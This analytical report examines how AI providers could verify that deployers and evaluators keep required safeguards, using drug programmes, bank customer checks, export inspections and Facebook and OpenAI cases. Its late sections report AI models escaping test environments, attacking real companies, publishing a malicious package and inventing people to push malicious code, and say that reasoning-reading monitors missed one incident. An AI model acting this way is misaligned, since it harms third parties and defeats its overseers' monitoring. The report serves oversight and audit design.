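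*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) examined what happened to prescriptions for these products under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older and disabled people. The claims data ran from 2010 to 2014 and included 99,601 such prescriptions.

Prescribing fell by 27 per cent when the programme began, but it started to rise again after about a year and eventually returned to its earlier level. The number of doctors who prescribed the products stayed lower, so each wrote more prescriptions on average. Enrolment seems to have discouraged occasional prescribers much more than frequent ones.

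The programme did better on opioid tolerance. Before it, about 30 per cent of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth when the programme began and kept falling. But 72 per cent of all prescriptions in the study went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year, and the main analysis found no significant change in that share. The programme may therefore have improved compliance with the tolerance condition while barely affecting compliance with the cancer condition.

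This improvement is hard to reconcile with the manufacturers' figures of 35 to 55 per cent. The two analyses cover different patients and years, and Fleischman and colleagues used a lenient test, counting a patient as lacking tolerance only if the patient's earlier opioid doses were too low over all five periods examined, which ranged from a week to three months. Their study had no randomised comparison group, but opioid prescribing as a whole showed no similar drop when the programme started, so a general trend is a less likely explanation.

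More generally, the evidence that such programmes work is mixed. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports that 63 drugs or drug classes had one in May 2023, and that 59 of these had restrictions such as training, registries or required tests. It adds that the inspector general of the US health department had questioned the programmes' effectiveness ten years earlier.

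A provider could still borrow the idea of a closed chain. Anthropic could require a software firm to register every employer that uses its ranking tool and to refuse service to any that are unregistered. The firm might list them in the "user profiles" that deployers can already send to Anthropic. Registration alone would probably not make employers review rankings properly, just as enrolment did not keep fentanyl from patients without cancer, but it would let auditors draw a random sample that includes employers.

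Software firms would dislike giving Anthropic a list of their customers, because the list is commercially valuable and Anthropic might one day compete with them. An independent body could hold the list and give Anthropic only the audit results.

### Audit guidance for AI customers

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* on 22 June 2026. The guidelines define an AI customer as an organisation that uses AI services or applications and is responsible for its own controls. The employer with the ranking tool fits this definition well. The software firm that sells the tool is closer to what the guidelines call an application provider.

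Under the guidelines, customers are to "conduct or commission" an independent audit of their own use of AI at least once a year. Auditors confirm that the people who manage the AI systems do not control the assessment, and that a board committee or similar body oversees it. This protects the auditor from the head of the AI team, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so the old conflict of interest remains. Gujarat's plants also commissioned outside firms, and those firms reported most of the plants as compliant.

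The guidelines also let customers plan their own audits. Auditors check that the schedule reflects the risk of each use and that significant changes lead to further assessments. This is sensible when a company wants to find its problems, but it would do little to catch a deployer that switches on its filter only for audits, because the deployer chooses the dates.

Many checks concern documents. Auditors confirm that policies exist, that someone has reviewed them within the past year, and that contracts with suppliers contain the right clauses. An employer could pass these checks with a policy on human review that its recruiters ignore.

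The guidelines are more demanding about filters. The control on output validation covers filtering and blocking. Auditors confirm that the customer has these mechanisms, tests them regularly with simulated attacks, fixes what the attacks reveal and measures how well the filter works. For software development, auditors ask for the actual prompt templates, configuration scripts and records of changes. An auditor who did all this would have decent evidence that a filter exists and some evidence that it works.

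The customer still runs its own attacks, and the auditor mainly confirms that they took place. The auditor could easily add a backcheck by picking twenty attacks at random from the customer's latest report and repeating them on the live product without notice. This might take an hour. If the filter stopped nineteen of the attacks according to the report but now stops eleven, the customer would have to explain the difference.

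Where the guidelines extend beyond the customer itself, they mostly cover its suppliers. Auditors check that the customer has assessed the companies that provide its models and applications, and that it asks them for evidence of how they develop their software. The employer would thus be checking the software firm and Anthropic, but to verify that its review condition is met, Anthropic needs evidence from the employer.

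The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has auditors confirm that a provider's independent assessments cover its own training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. Under the guidelines, a provider's audit planning should also account for the model's intended uses and terms of use. An auditor could reasonably take that as a reason to ask how the provider knows whether customers follow the terms, and what share of customers it checked last year.

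Under the guidelines, customers already write audit requirements into their contracts with suppliers. A provider could ask for contracts that place similar requirements on customers, so that the employer gives its audit report to the software firm and the software firm passes it to the provider. The report would be much stronger evidence if the employer had not chosen the auditor, and if someone had returned unannounced to repeat a few of the tests.

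## What identity and customer checks show

A provider can't ask an employer for its audit report unless it knows the employer exists. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because governments require them to check who their customers are and how much risk they pose. These are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Exporters of sensitive technology run similar checks, and some AI companies now ask their customers comparable questions.

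### How a KYC check works

The international rules for banks come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that set common standards and write them into national law. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, set out the documents these rules call for. If Anthropic applied a bank's procedure to the software firm with the ranking tool, it would take five steps:

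1. Identify the customer and its real owners. Anthropic would ask for proof that the firm exists, its registered address, its founding documents and a verified copy of the owner's passport.
2. Record the stated purpose, which here is ranking job applicants for employers.
3. Rate the risk. A hiring tool needs closer scrutiny than a recipe app.
4. Monitor what the firm does with its access, and compare it with the stated purpose.
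5. Report suspicious activity to the authorities.

A passport shows who a person is, but not whether they own a company. The real owner may have paid a stand-in to sign the forms. Unless the bank also confirms that the person owns the company, the account is in effect anonymous.

Monitoring is the only check that directly covers what a customer does after it gets access. The ownership documents, stated purpose and risk rating describe the customer when it applied, and a supplier has nothing to report unless it finds something through monitoring.

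### Requests for anonymous companies

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers to test whether businesses follow such rules. They wrote to corporate service providers, which set up companies for other people. Many of these companies are shell companies, which do no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. A criminal who owns one anonymously is very hard to trace, so the rules require the service provider to identify the owner.

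For *Global Shell Games*, researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 service providers in 182 countries. The researchers and their assistants used 21 invented identities, according to Sharman's *Global Shell Games* post on the Global Anticorruption Blog (2014). Some of the supposed customers looked harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. The team also varied the wording of the emails, for example by offering to pay extra or mentioning international law.

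The warning signs did not make service providers more careful. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that offering to pay a premium reduced compliance. Fewer providers replied when there were signs of corruption, but the rate of compliance also fell. Mentioning international law made no significant difference.

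In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that a substantial number were willing to break the rules. Surprisingly, firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied significantly less than firms in developing countries or tax havens. Firms in tax havens also responded when an email mentioned international law. One possible reason is that rich countries have spent years pressing tax havens to enforce the rules, while scrutinizing their own firms less.

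A model provider that rated deployers' risk by country could make the same mistake. It might inspect a start-up in the Seychelles closely and approve one in Delaware with little checking, although a firm's address may be a poor predictor of how well it follows the rules.

### The same test on banks

For a later experiment, the three researchers turned to banks, which face much stricter supervision than the firms that sell companies. Because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, they formed real companies instead of inventing identities as before, and had assistants ask for accounts under their own names. The companies came from places with different reputations: Australia and New Zealand to look low-risk, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh to suggest corruption, the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles to suggest a tax haven, and Pakistan to suggest terrorist financing. In some emails,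 the assistants insisted that the owner's identity stay secret. The stated turnover ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

According to the 2021 draft, the team sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks and received 3,532 replies, or 23 per cent. The missing replies are hard to interpret, because a bank may ignore a suspicious customer on purpose. But about three quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless enquiry the team sent beforehand, so most of them probably don't answer such emails.

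In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) conclude that banks barely distinguished, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk customers in whether they replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner. In the draft, the most alarming emails made banks somewhat more likely to refuse, but not more likely to ask for proof of ownership. The 116 scholars the team had surveyed expected banks to react much more strongly.

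Banks gave no more attention to a customer with a turnover of $30 million than to one with $500,000, so greed doesn't explain the result well. Findley and colleagues suggest that bank staff follow organisational scripts, or standard routines that they apply to every applicant. The experiment recorded only what banks asked for by email, and some may have asked for more before opening an account.

Model providers also risk relying on scripts. If every applicant fills in the same form and is automatically approved, the provider will treat a hospital's triage tool and a recipe app the same way, despite having asked what each is for. Most of the providers PIRG approached for its toy tests did not even ask what the product was.

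### TD Bank's unmonitored trillions

Good checks when a customer signs up would not have been enough at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to other offences, and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion. According to the Justice Department's account, reproduced in the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), parts of the bank's anti-money-laundering programme "appeared adequate on paper", but 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank had deliberately excluded most cheques and many electronic transfers from its automatic monitoring.

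Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One of them deposited large amounts of cash in nominee accounts, which people hold on behalf of someone else, and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The employees then failed to name the depositor in legally required reports. Knowing the account holder's name is of little use if someone else is using the account and nobody records who that is.

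Another network moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts before the bank reported it. Five employees helped a third network by issuing dozens of ATM cards, which the network used to withdraw money in Colombia.

More than $5 billion also passed through accounts after the bank had decided to close them. Regulators and the bank's internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring, but executives would not increase the budget. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, even as it launched new products.

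Model providers monitor a much larger share of their traffic, but their software doesn't check for missing reviewers. The monitoring therefore doesn't show whether customers follow the review rule, even if the provider has a copy of every customer's passport.

### Visiting foreign buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods with military uses, including advanced AI chips. Besides checking paperwork, it sends officers abroad on end-use checks to see whether buyers are who they claim to be and are using the goods as agreed. A provider would have to do something similar to find out whether a distant deployer keeps its promises.

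The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 took place before BIS granted a licence, and 1,786 after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 per cent of all the checks. A bill reproduced by Congress.wiki says there were 11 such officers in 2025, which would mean almost 150 checks each in a year.

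These visits cover a tiny share of exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found 642 checks for about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, or about one for every 14,600. BIS tries to pick the riskiest shipments, so a buyer that looks suspicious is more likely to be visited than that figure suggests.

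It is doubtful whether BIS picks them well. Its specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, found that their methods varied. One looked at shipments 12 months old, and another went back as far as five years. Most of those interviewed did not indicate that they used the official guidelines on priorities, and one had not heard of them. None carried out a risk assessment, and they kept no record of the analysis behind their choices.

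BIS gives each check one of three ratings. The table shows the results of the 676 checks relating mainly to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | What it means | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer uses the goods as the rules require | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of a violation | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | 94 | 14% |

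The unverified group includes buyers who would not cooperate or whom the officer could not find. The failure rate is 6 per cent if only proven problems count, but it would be almost 20 per cent if every unverified buyer were also counted as a failure. Neither figure describes exports in general, because BIS chose these shipments for being suspicious. A provider should likewise report separately how many deployers never answered its questions.

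Results also depend on whom an agency chooses to check. The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for weapons and other defence goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that just under a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable. Because the two agencies choose their cases differently, this figure doesn't show that buyers of weapons cheat more often than buyers of chips.

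### When a buyer refuses a visit

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't enter a foreign company's premises by force, and the company's government may obstruct its checks. A former US official told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's Ministry of Commerce sometimes gave American officers only half a day to complete a check.

Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains the deadlines BIS set for such cases in October 2022. If a check has not happened within 60 days of the request, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List, which brings extra restrictions and scrutiny. If the check still hasn't happened after another 60 days because the host government won't cooperate, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, which severely restricts its access to American goods.

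Under this rule, BIS can restrict a company because a check is missing, without having to prove a violation it can't see. Model providers also face violations they can't see, and could write a similar rule into their contracts. A deployer that didn't show its review records within 60 days of a request would lose the right to use the model for hiring or lending, whatever the records contained.

The threat of being listed works only if officials act on it. Of the 65 Russia-related checks that ended as unverified in fiscal 2023, only eight led to a listing on the Unverified List. In one case, the company had not answered the request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody put it forward, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. Across both years, officials never added 15 companies even to the internal watch list that triggers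 closer scrutiny of future licences, and they added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them.

The China audit found similar neglect. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in the system, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. BIS managers did not know this until the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General told them. The software could not send reminders, so supervisors had to look up each case by hand. A provider that promised to inspect deployers could easily make the same mistake and assume that every inspection on its list had happened.

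Even a thorough visit may be to the wrong company. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, the named buyers were hiding the real one.

### Rules for cloud computing

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, republished by Justia (2024), is based on two executive orders. It would require a customer identification programme, set conditions for foreign resellers and cover the use of rented computers to train large AI models.

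The proposal had not become a rule by March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked one of the two orders, the one that dealt specifically with AI. The other rests on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which the president extended in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). The extension preserves the proposal's legal basis, but it is unclear whether the department still intends to finish the rule.

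A narrower duty took effect on 19 November under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Data centres, chip factories and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect owners. The duty is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they cannot buy.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which corresponds to several hundred of the best AI chips. Data centres that already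 serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

The rule depends mainly on who owns the customer and how much computing it rents. It makes an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, so a data centre that relies on the exception needs to know something about what the customer runs. But the rule requires nothing of an American employer that uses a model to reject job applicants, and most deployers never rent enough computing to approach its threshold.

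### What AI providers ask

In 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models. The document identifies a person connected with the organisation, which makes it harder to open accounts under invented names. It does not show what product the organisation is building or what filters it has installed.

Other programmes offer looser safeguards to customers who pass a check. Models refuse many questions about hacking or dangerous biology, which frustrates people who defend networks or develop vaccines. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let customers in these fields apply for access with adjusted safeguards. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in 2026, is a similar programme for security work. In these programmes, the provider relies on knowing the customer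 in place of a safeguard, but the checks don't verify that the customer has safeguards of its own.

Knowing the customer may not be enough even for that purpose. Anthropic's policy allows security testing on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. A qualified tester with a clean record can attack a network without its owner's permission, and the requests to Claude might look the same as those for a permitted test. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to ask for the owner's written permission for each job. The usage policy leaves the entry criteria to each programme and sets no date for rechecking customers who have passed.

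Cohere asks developers about the product itself. ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Use-Case Disclosure and Approval* (2026) quotes Cohere's usage policy, which tells developers to "outline and get approval for their use case" before they use its models, and to document the application's possible harms. This is closer to the reviews that OpenAI gave up in 2022, and it lets Cohere reject a bad idea. But the developer writes both the outline and the list of harms, so the evidence is self-certification. The clause doesn't mention any later check that the product matches the description.

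A stated purpose becomes much more useful if the provider compares it with traffic. Suppose 150 of a provider's 2,000 deployers declare that they rank job applicants, and a classifier finds such rankings in the traffic of 210 accounts. Of those accounts, 130 belong to deployers that declared this use. The provider should write to the other 80 and ask what they are doing. Some will be classifier errors, and some will belong to firms that added a hiring feature after they signed up and didn't think to tell the provider. The 20 deployers that declared this use but weren't flagged by the classifier may not have launched yet, or may send their traffic through a cloud platform that the provider can't see.

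### Fraudulent accounts and unauthorised resellers

People who expect to fail an identity check can lie, or buy access from someone who has passed. Anthropic's policy bans many such tricks, including opening several accounts to avoid detection, returning after a ban through another account, and paying with stolen cards. It also bans unauthorised resale, such as by services that route customers' requests through ordinary consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is making the request.

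In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had found thousands of fraudulent accounts, many run by services that resold access to Claude in places where the company does not offer it. These services spread requests over many accounts, mixed different customers' traffic and replaced accounts that Anthropic had banned. Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploited these routes most often. Giving trusted groups special access therefore gives outsiders a reason to pose as members.

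Resale undermines most other kinds of verification. Suppose 300 small firms buy Claude from an unauthorised reseller that runs 40 accounts. Anthropic sees 40 customers, none of which is a real deployer. The 300 firms may never have seen its usage policy, and no random sample of Anthropic's customers could include them. If Anthropic finds a harmful pattern in one account, it can't tell which firm caused it. The firms may also be getting the wrong model, since tests of unofficial resellers have found answers that differ from the official service's.

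Stricter identity checks could increase the resale of verified accounts. They raise the value of an account that has already passed, and some honest customers may also turn to resellers because they find the forms too slow.

### What a verified identity makes possible

Reliable identity checks let a provider exclude customers it does not want, such as firms in countries it doesn't serve, and trace conduct across accounts. If one owner controls six companies, the provider can combine their alerts and notice a pattern of activity that would look harmless in any one account. After OpenAI suspended FoloToy, outsiders could not tell whether the toymaker had opened an account under another name. An ownership check might have settled this.

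The largest benefit of identity checks is probably that they make penalties an effective deterrent. The earlier deterrence example assumed that a deployer caught without its $50,000 filter could not return, and so lost $400,000. A shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes only days to set up, as Findley and colleagues note. If a banned deployer can return through a new one for $3,000, and audits detect a missing filter 80 per cent of the time, going without the filter costs it only $2,400 on average even if it is certain to be audited. No audit rate would then make the filter worth buying. If the provider can recognise the owner behind the new company, the loss is again $400,000, and auditing about 16 per cent of deployers is enough.

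Audits are still needed to find missing safety measures, because a customer's file doesn't reveal them. Suppose a clinic builds a symptom checker and passes every check. The provider has the clinic's registration, its owner's passport, a truthful description of the product and the licence of the doctor who will review the answers. Six months later the doctor leaves, and the clinic starts sending answers to patients without review. The registration, passport and product description are still accurate, and the doctor's licence is still valid, although the doctor now works elsewhere.

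## Case reports: how missing safeguards came to light

A provider that relies on the clinic's file will learn that the doctor has left only if someone reports it or a patient is harmed. Most companies that discovered missing safeguards learned of them in similar ways, from journalists, another firm's mishap or a developer's open refusal. Few found them through a check designed for that purpose.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

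In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan obtained information on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's later estimate. A friend who had never heard of the app could prevent that collection only by finding a setting on a separate page, according to the US Department of Justice. Kogan broke Facebook's rules for developers by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy.

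The Guardian reported the transfer in December 2015. Facebook removed the app and told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and certify that they had done so. Both eventually did, but Facebook did not inspect anyone's computers and had no other evidence of deletion. In March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times reported, with help from a former employee, that copies of the data still existed. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress the next month that the company had "considered it a closed case" and should not have taken Cambridge Analytica's word for it.

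Deletion is unusually hard to verify because an auditor who finds no copies may have missed one on a drive in somebody's desk. Facebook could still have checked much more thoroughly by searching the main servers and questioning staff than by relying on a signed statement. It sent auditors to Cambridge Analytica's London office in March 2018, more than two years after the first report. Britain's data-protection regulator asked them to leave so that they would not disturb its own investigation.

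In a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, Facebook agreed to run a privacy programme that addressed the risks of giving app developers access to user data, according to a Department of Justice filing. In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules. The government also alleged that Facebook was more lenient towards developers that brought it more money. A model provider faces the same conflict of interest when its largest customer breaks a rule.

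Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order that requires it to cut off developers that fail to certify that they follow its rules, according to a statement by the FTC (2019). Cambridge Analytica had certified too, so the order does not rely on certification alone. Facebook must also monitor developers through manual reviews and automated scans, and audit or test their compliance at least once a year. It must base penalties on the seriousness of the violation and the developer's record, so it cannot spare a developer for being a profitable partner. An outside assessor whom Zuckerberg does not control sees the company's written privacy reviews, according to the FTC.

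Bloomberg Law's *FTC Approves Settlement With Former Cambridge Analytica CEO* (2019) reported that in December 2019 the FTC ordered Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive to delete the data the app had collected. Kogan had certified more than three years earlier that the data had been deleted.

### OpenAI's reviews before launch

When OpenAI began offering access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, it tried to prevent harm by reviewing products before they opened to the public. Developers could experiment in private without approval, but to launch a product they had to describe it, its users and its safeguards. OpenAI could then approve the product, refuse it or ask for changes. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it would not permit tools for generating tweets, and the following month it added a table of requirements for particular kinds of use, according to the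 changelog that also records the end of App Review.

Through the reviews, OpenAI obtained a list of products, with the purpose of each and the safeguards its developer had promised. Few providers have such a list today. But the developers supplied this information themselves, before the public had used their products.

In AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the Utah start-up Latitude, players type what their character does and an OpenAI model continues the story. Wired reported in May 2021 that a new monitoring system at OpenAI had revealed players generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act, and Latitude added a filter.

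In this case the provider's traffic was good evidence, because a reader can recognise such a story as forbidden without knowing anything about the game. However, the traffic showed only the misuse, and OpenAI inferred from it that the game needed a stronger safeguard.

The new filter worked badly at first. Players complained that it flagged harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and many were angry to learn that staff might read private stories it had flagged. An auditor who checked only whether Latitude had installed a filter would have recorded full compliance. Latitude later moved the game to other companies' models.

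Project December came to OpenAI's attention when its developer, the game designer Jason Rohrer, asked for a larger usage allowance. His website let people talk to chatbots and create their own. In July 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle published a story about a man who had used the site to imitate his dead fiancée. Rohrer made the request after the story drew many new visitors.

According to The Register, OpenAI then required Rohrer to stop users from creating their own chatbots, add a content filter and install a tool to monitor conversations for misuse. Rohrer refused, considering the conversations private, and OpenAI ended the site's access in September 2021. Rohrer switched to other models.

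OpenAI found this violation without any verification because the developer announced it. A less candid developer could have agreed to all three conditions, installed nothing, and kept the larger allowance until OpenAI noticed a problem in the traffic. Case-by-case review therefore tended to catch developers who were honest about what they would not do.

### Why the reviews ended

OpenAI removed the waiting list for access in November 2021, citing progress on safety, and dropped the reviews and the register about a year later.

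Growth is part of the explanation. OpenAI counted just over 300 applications built on GPT-3 in March 2021. If each review took three hours, one person could have reviewed them all in about six months. At the same pace, reviewing one product for each of the 18,000 organisations on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in late 2023 would have taken 54,000 hours, or about thirty people working full time for a year. OpenAI could have afforded thirty reviewers, but the delay was probably harder to accept. Developers who had to wait for approval before launch and after each major change could lose customers to competitors whose suppliers didn't require it.

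OpenAI also moved from approving types of product to what its changelog calls an "outcomes-based" approach. Monitoring software could look for bad outcomes in live traffic. This made sense for AI Dungeon, where the problem was what players typed, but it was a poor way to check human review.

### Test environments that were not sealed

In 2026 Anthropic learned that a safeguard was missing at one of its contractors. Before releasing a model, Anthropic pays outside firms to test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks. It switches off the filters that would normally block such attacks so that the tests measure what the model can do. The main remaining safeguard is isolation, which means the model attacks fictional companies on a test network with no way to reach real ones. Anthropic depended on these firms for a safeguard on systems it did not run, as a developer depends on deployers,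 although the firms are not deployers in the usual sense.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. All three involved tests built by Irregular, a security company:

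- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

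According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access. Anthropic believed this too, and blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and that its staff normally check invented company names against real ones but had missed a little-known web domain. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says that each of the three incidents involved a different one.

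Anthropic held full transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, which is far better evidence than a provider normally has about a deployer. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that, for evaluations, the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one. A 95 per cent chance would have required a sample of about 55,000.

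Checking the safeguard itself would have been much easier. The open connection rarely led to an attack on a real company, but it was there whether or not a model used it. A program that tried to load a public web page from inside the test environment would probably have exposed the fault within seconds.

Nobody outside the two companies reported the intrusions either. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected them. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that the earliest known incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. He also asked whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and who was responsible for reading them.

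In September Anthropic disclosed an even earlier incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems. The July search had missed this incident because Anthropic checked only runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Its mistaken belief about which environments were sealed had therefore also limited the search for the damage. Staff came across the transcripts in August, while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator that had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

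Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that Claude had attacked real systems because it took them for part of the exercise. By September Anthropic thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. In effect, the model was certifying its own behaviour. Another set of monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably.

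### An evaluator that left the internet on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident with a different cause. AISI's *Incident Report* says AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5 and one involved an OpenAI model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval, but a human maintainer refused.

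An inspector who compared AISI's network with its plans would have found no discrepancy. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed specifically for the evaluation. Open internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

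### What Anthropic now requires of evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and drew up practices for every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards:

1. By default, the test environment has no internet access and connects only to the model's API. The evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
2. The evaluator first has the model itself look for ways out, under close human supervision.
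3. The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot find one within the rules is more likely to look elsewhere.
4. The prompt says which systems are in scope and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
5. A monitor follows each run live, alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes out of scope.

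In August Anthropic said it had asked partners to commit to these practices, and by September it was calling them requirements. They are much stricter than the earlier arrangement, and the first directly tests whether the safeguard exists. But the evaluator runs that test, so committing to it is still self-certification unless someone else looks at the results.

Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its vendors, and one of them could be very simple. Before each evaluation, a script inside the test environment could try to contact a server that Anthropic controls. If the message arrived, Anthropic would know without a site visit that the environment was open. If no message arrived, that would be weaker evidence that the environment was closed, since the network might block that server and leave other routes open.

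Outside scrutiny of Anthropic has also grown. Its agreement with METR covers transcripts from beyond the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. METR also runs its own tests, and METR (2026) reports that an initial scan found no evidence that models had attacked third parties during them.

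The new practices don't apply to businesses that use Anthropic's ordinary models with their safeguards on. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for those customers the next day. Under those safeguards, customers investigate their own alerts.

### Claude in the Maven system

A provider may see even less of how a military uses its model than of how a bank does. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Anthropic does not allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Amodei describes the principle for strikes as "a human makes the final decision".

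US commanders used Claude in the war with Iran through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets and help match weapons to them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American operations, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children.

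In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike. Amodei answered, "I don’t know what role Claude or any other AI had" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). Amodei also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies and that, in Amodei's view, a human had made the final decision. The Next Web objects that someone who doesn't know how the model was used cannot know whether that principle was obeyed. The objection seems right, because although Amodei may have had general assurances about how the military approves strikes, these would only be the deployer's word and would not show what happened in this strike.

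Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September. Early on, US officials thought it unlikely that AI was to blame, according to New York Times reporting cited on Science Friday. Later press reports, also citing officials, blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it remains unproven that any required safeguard was missing.

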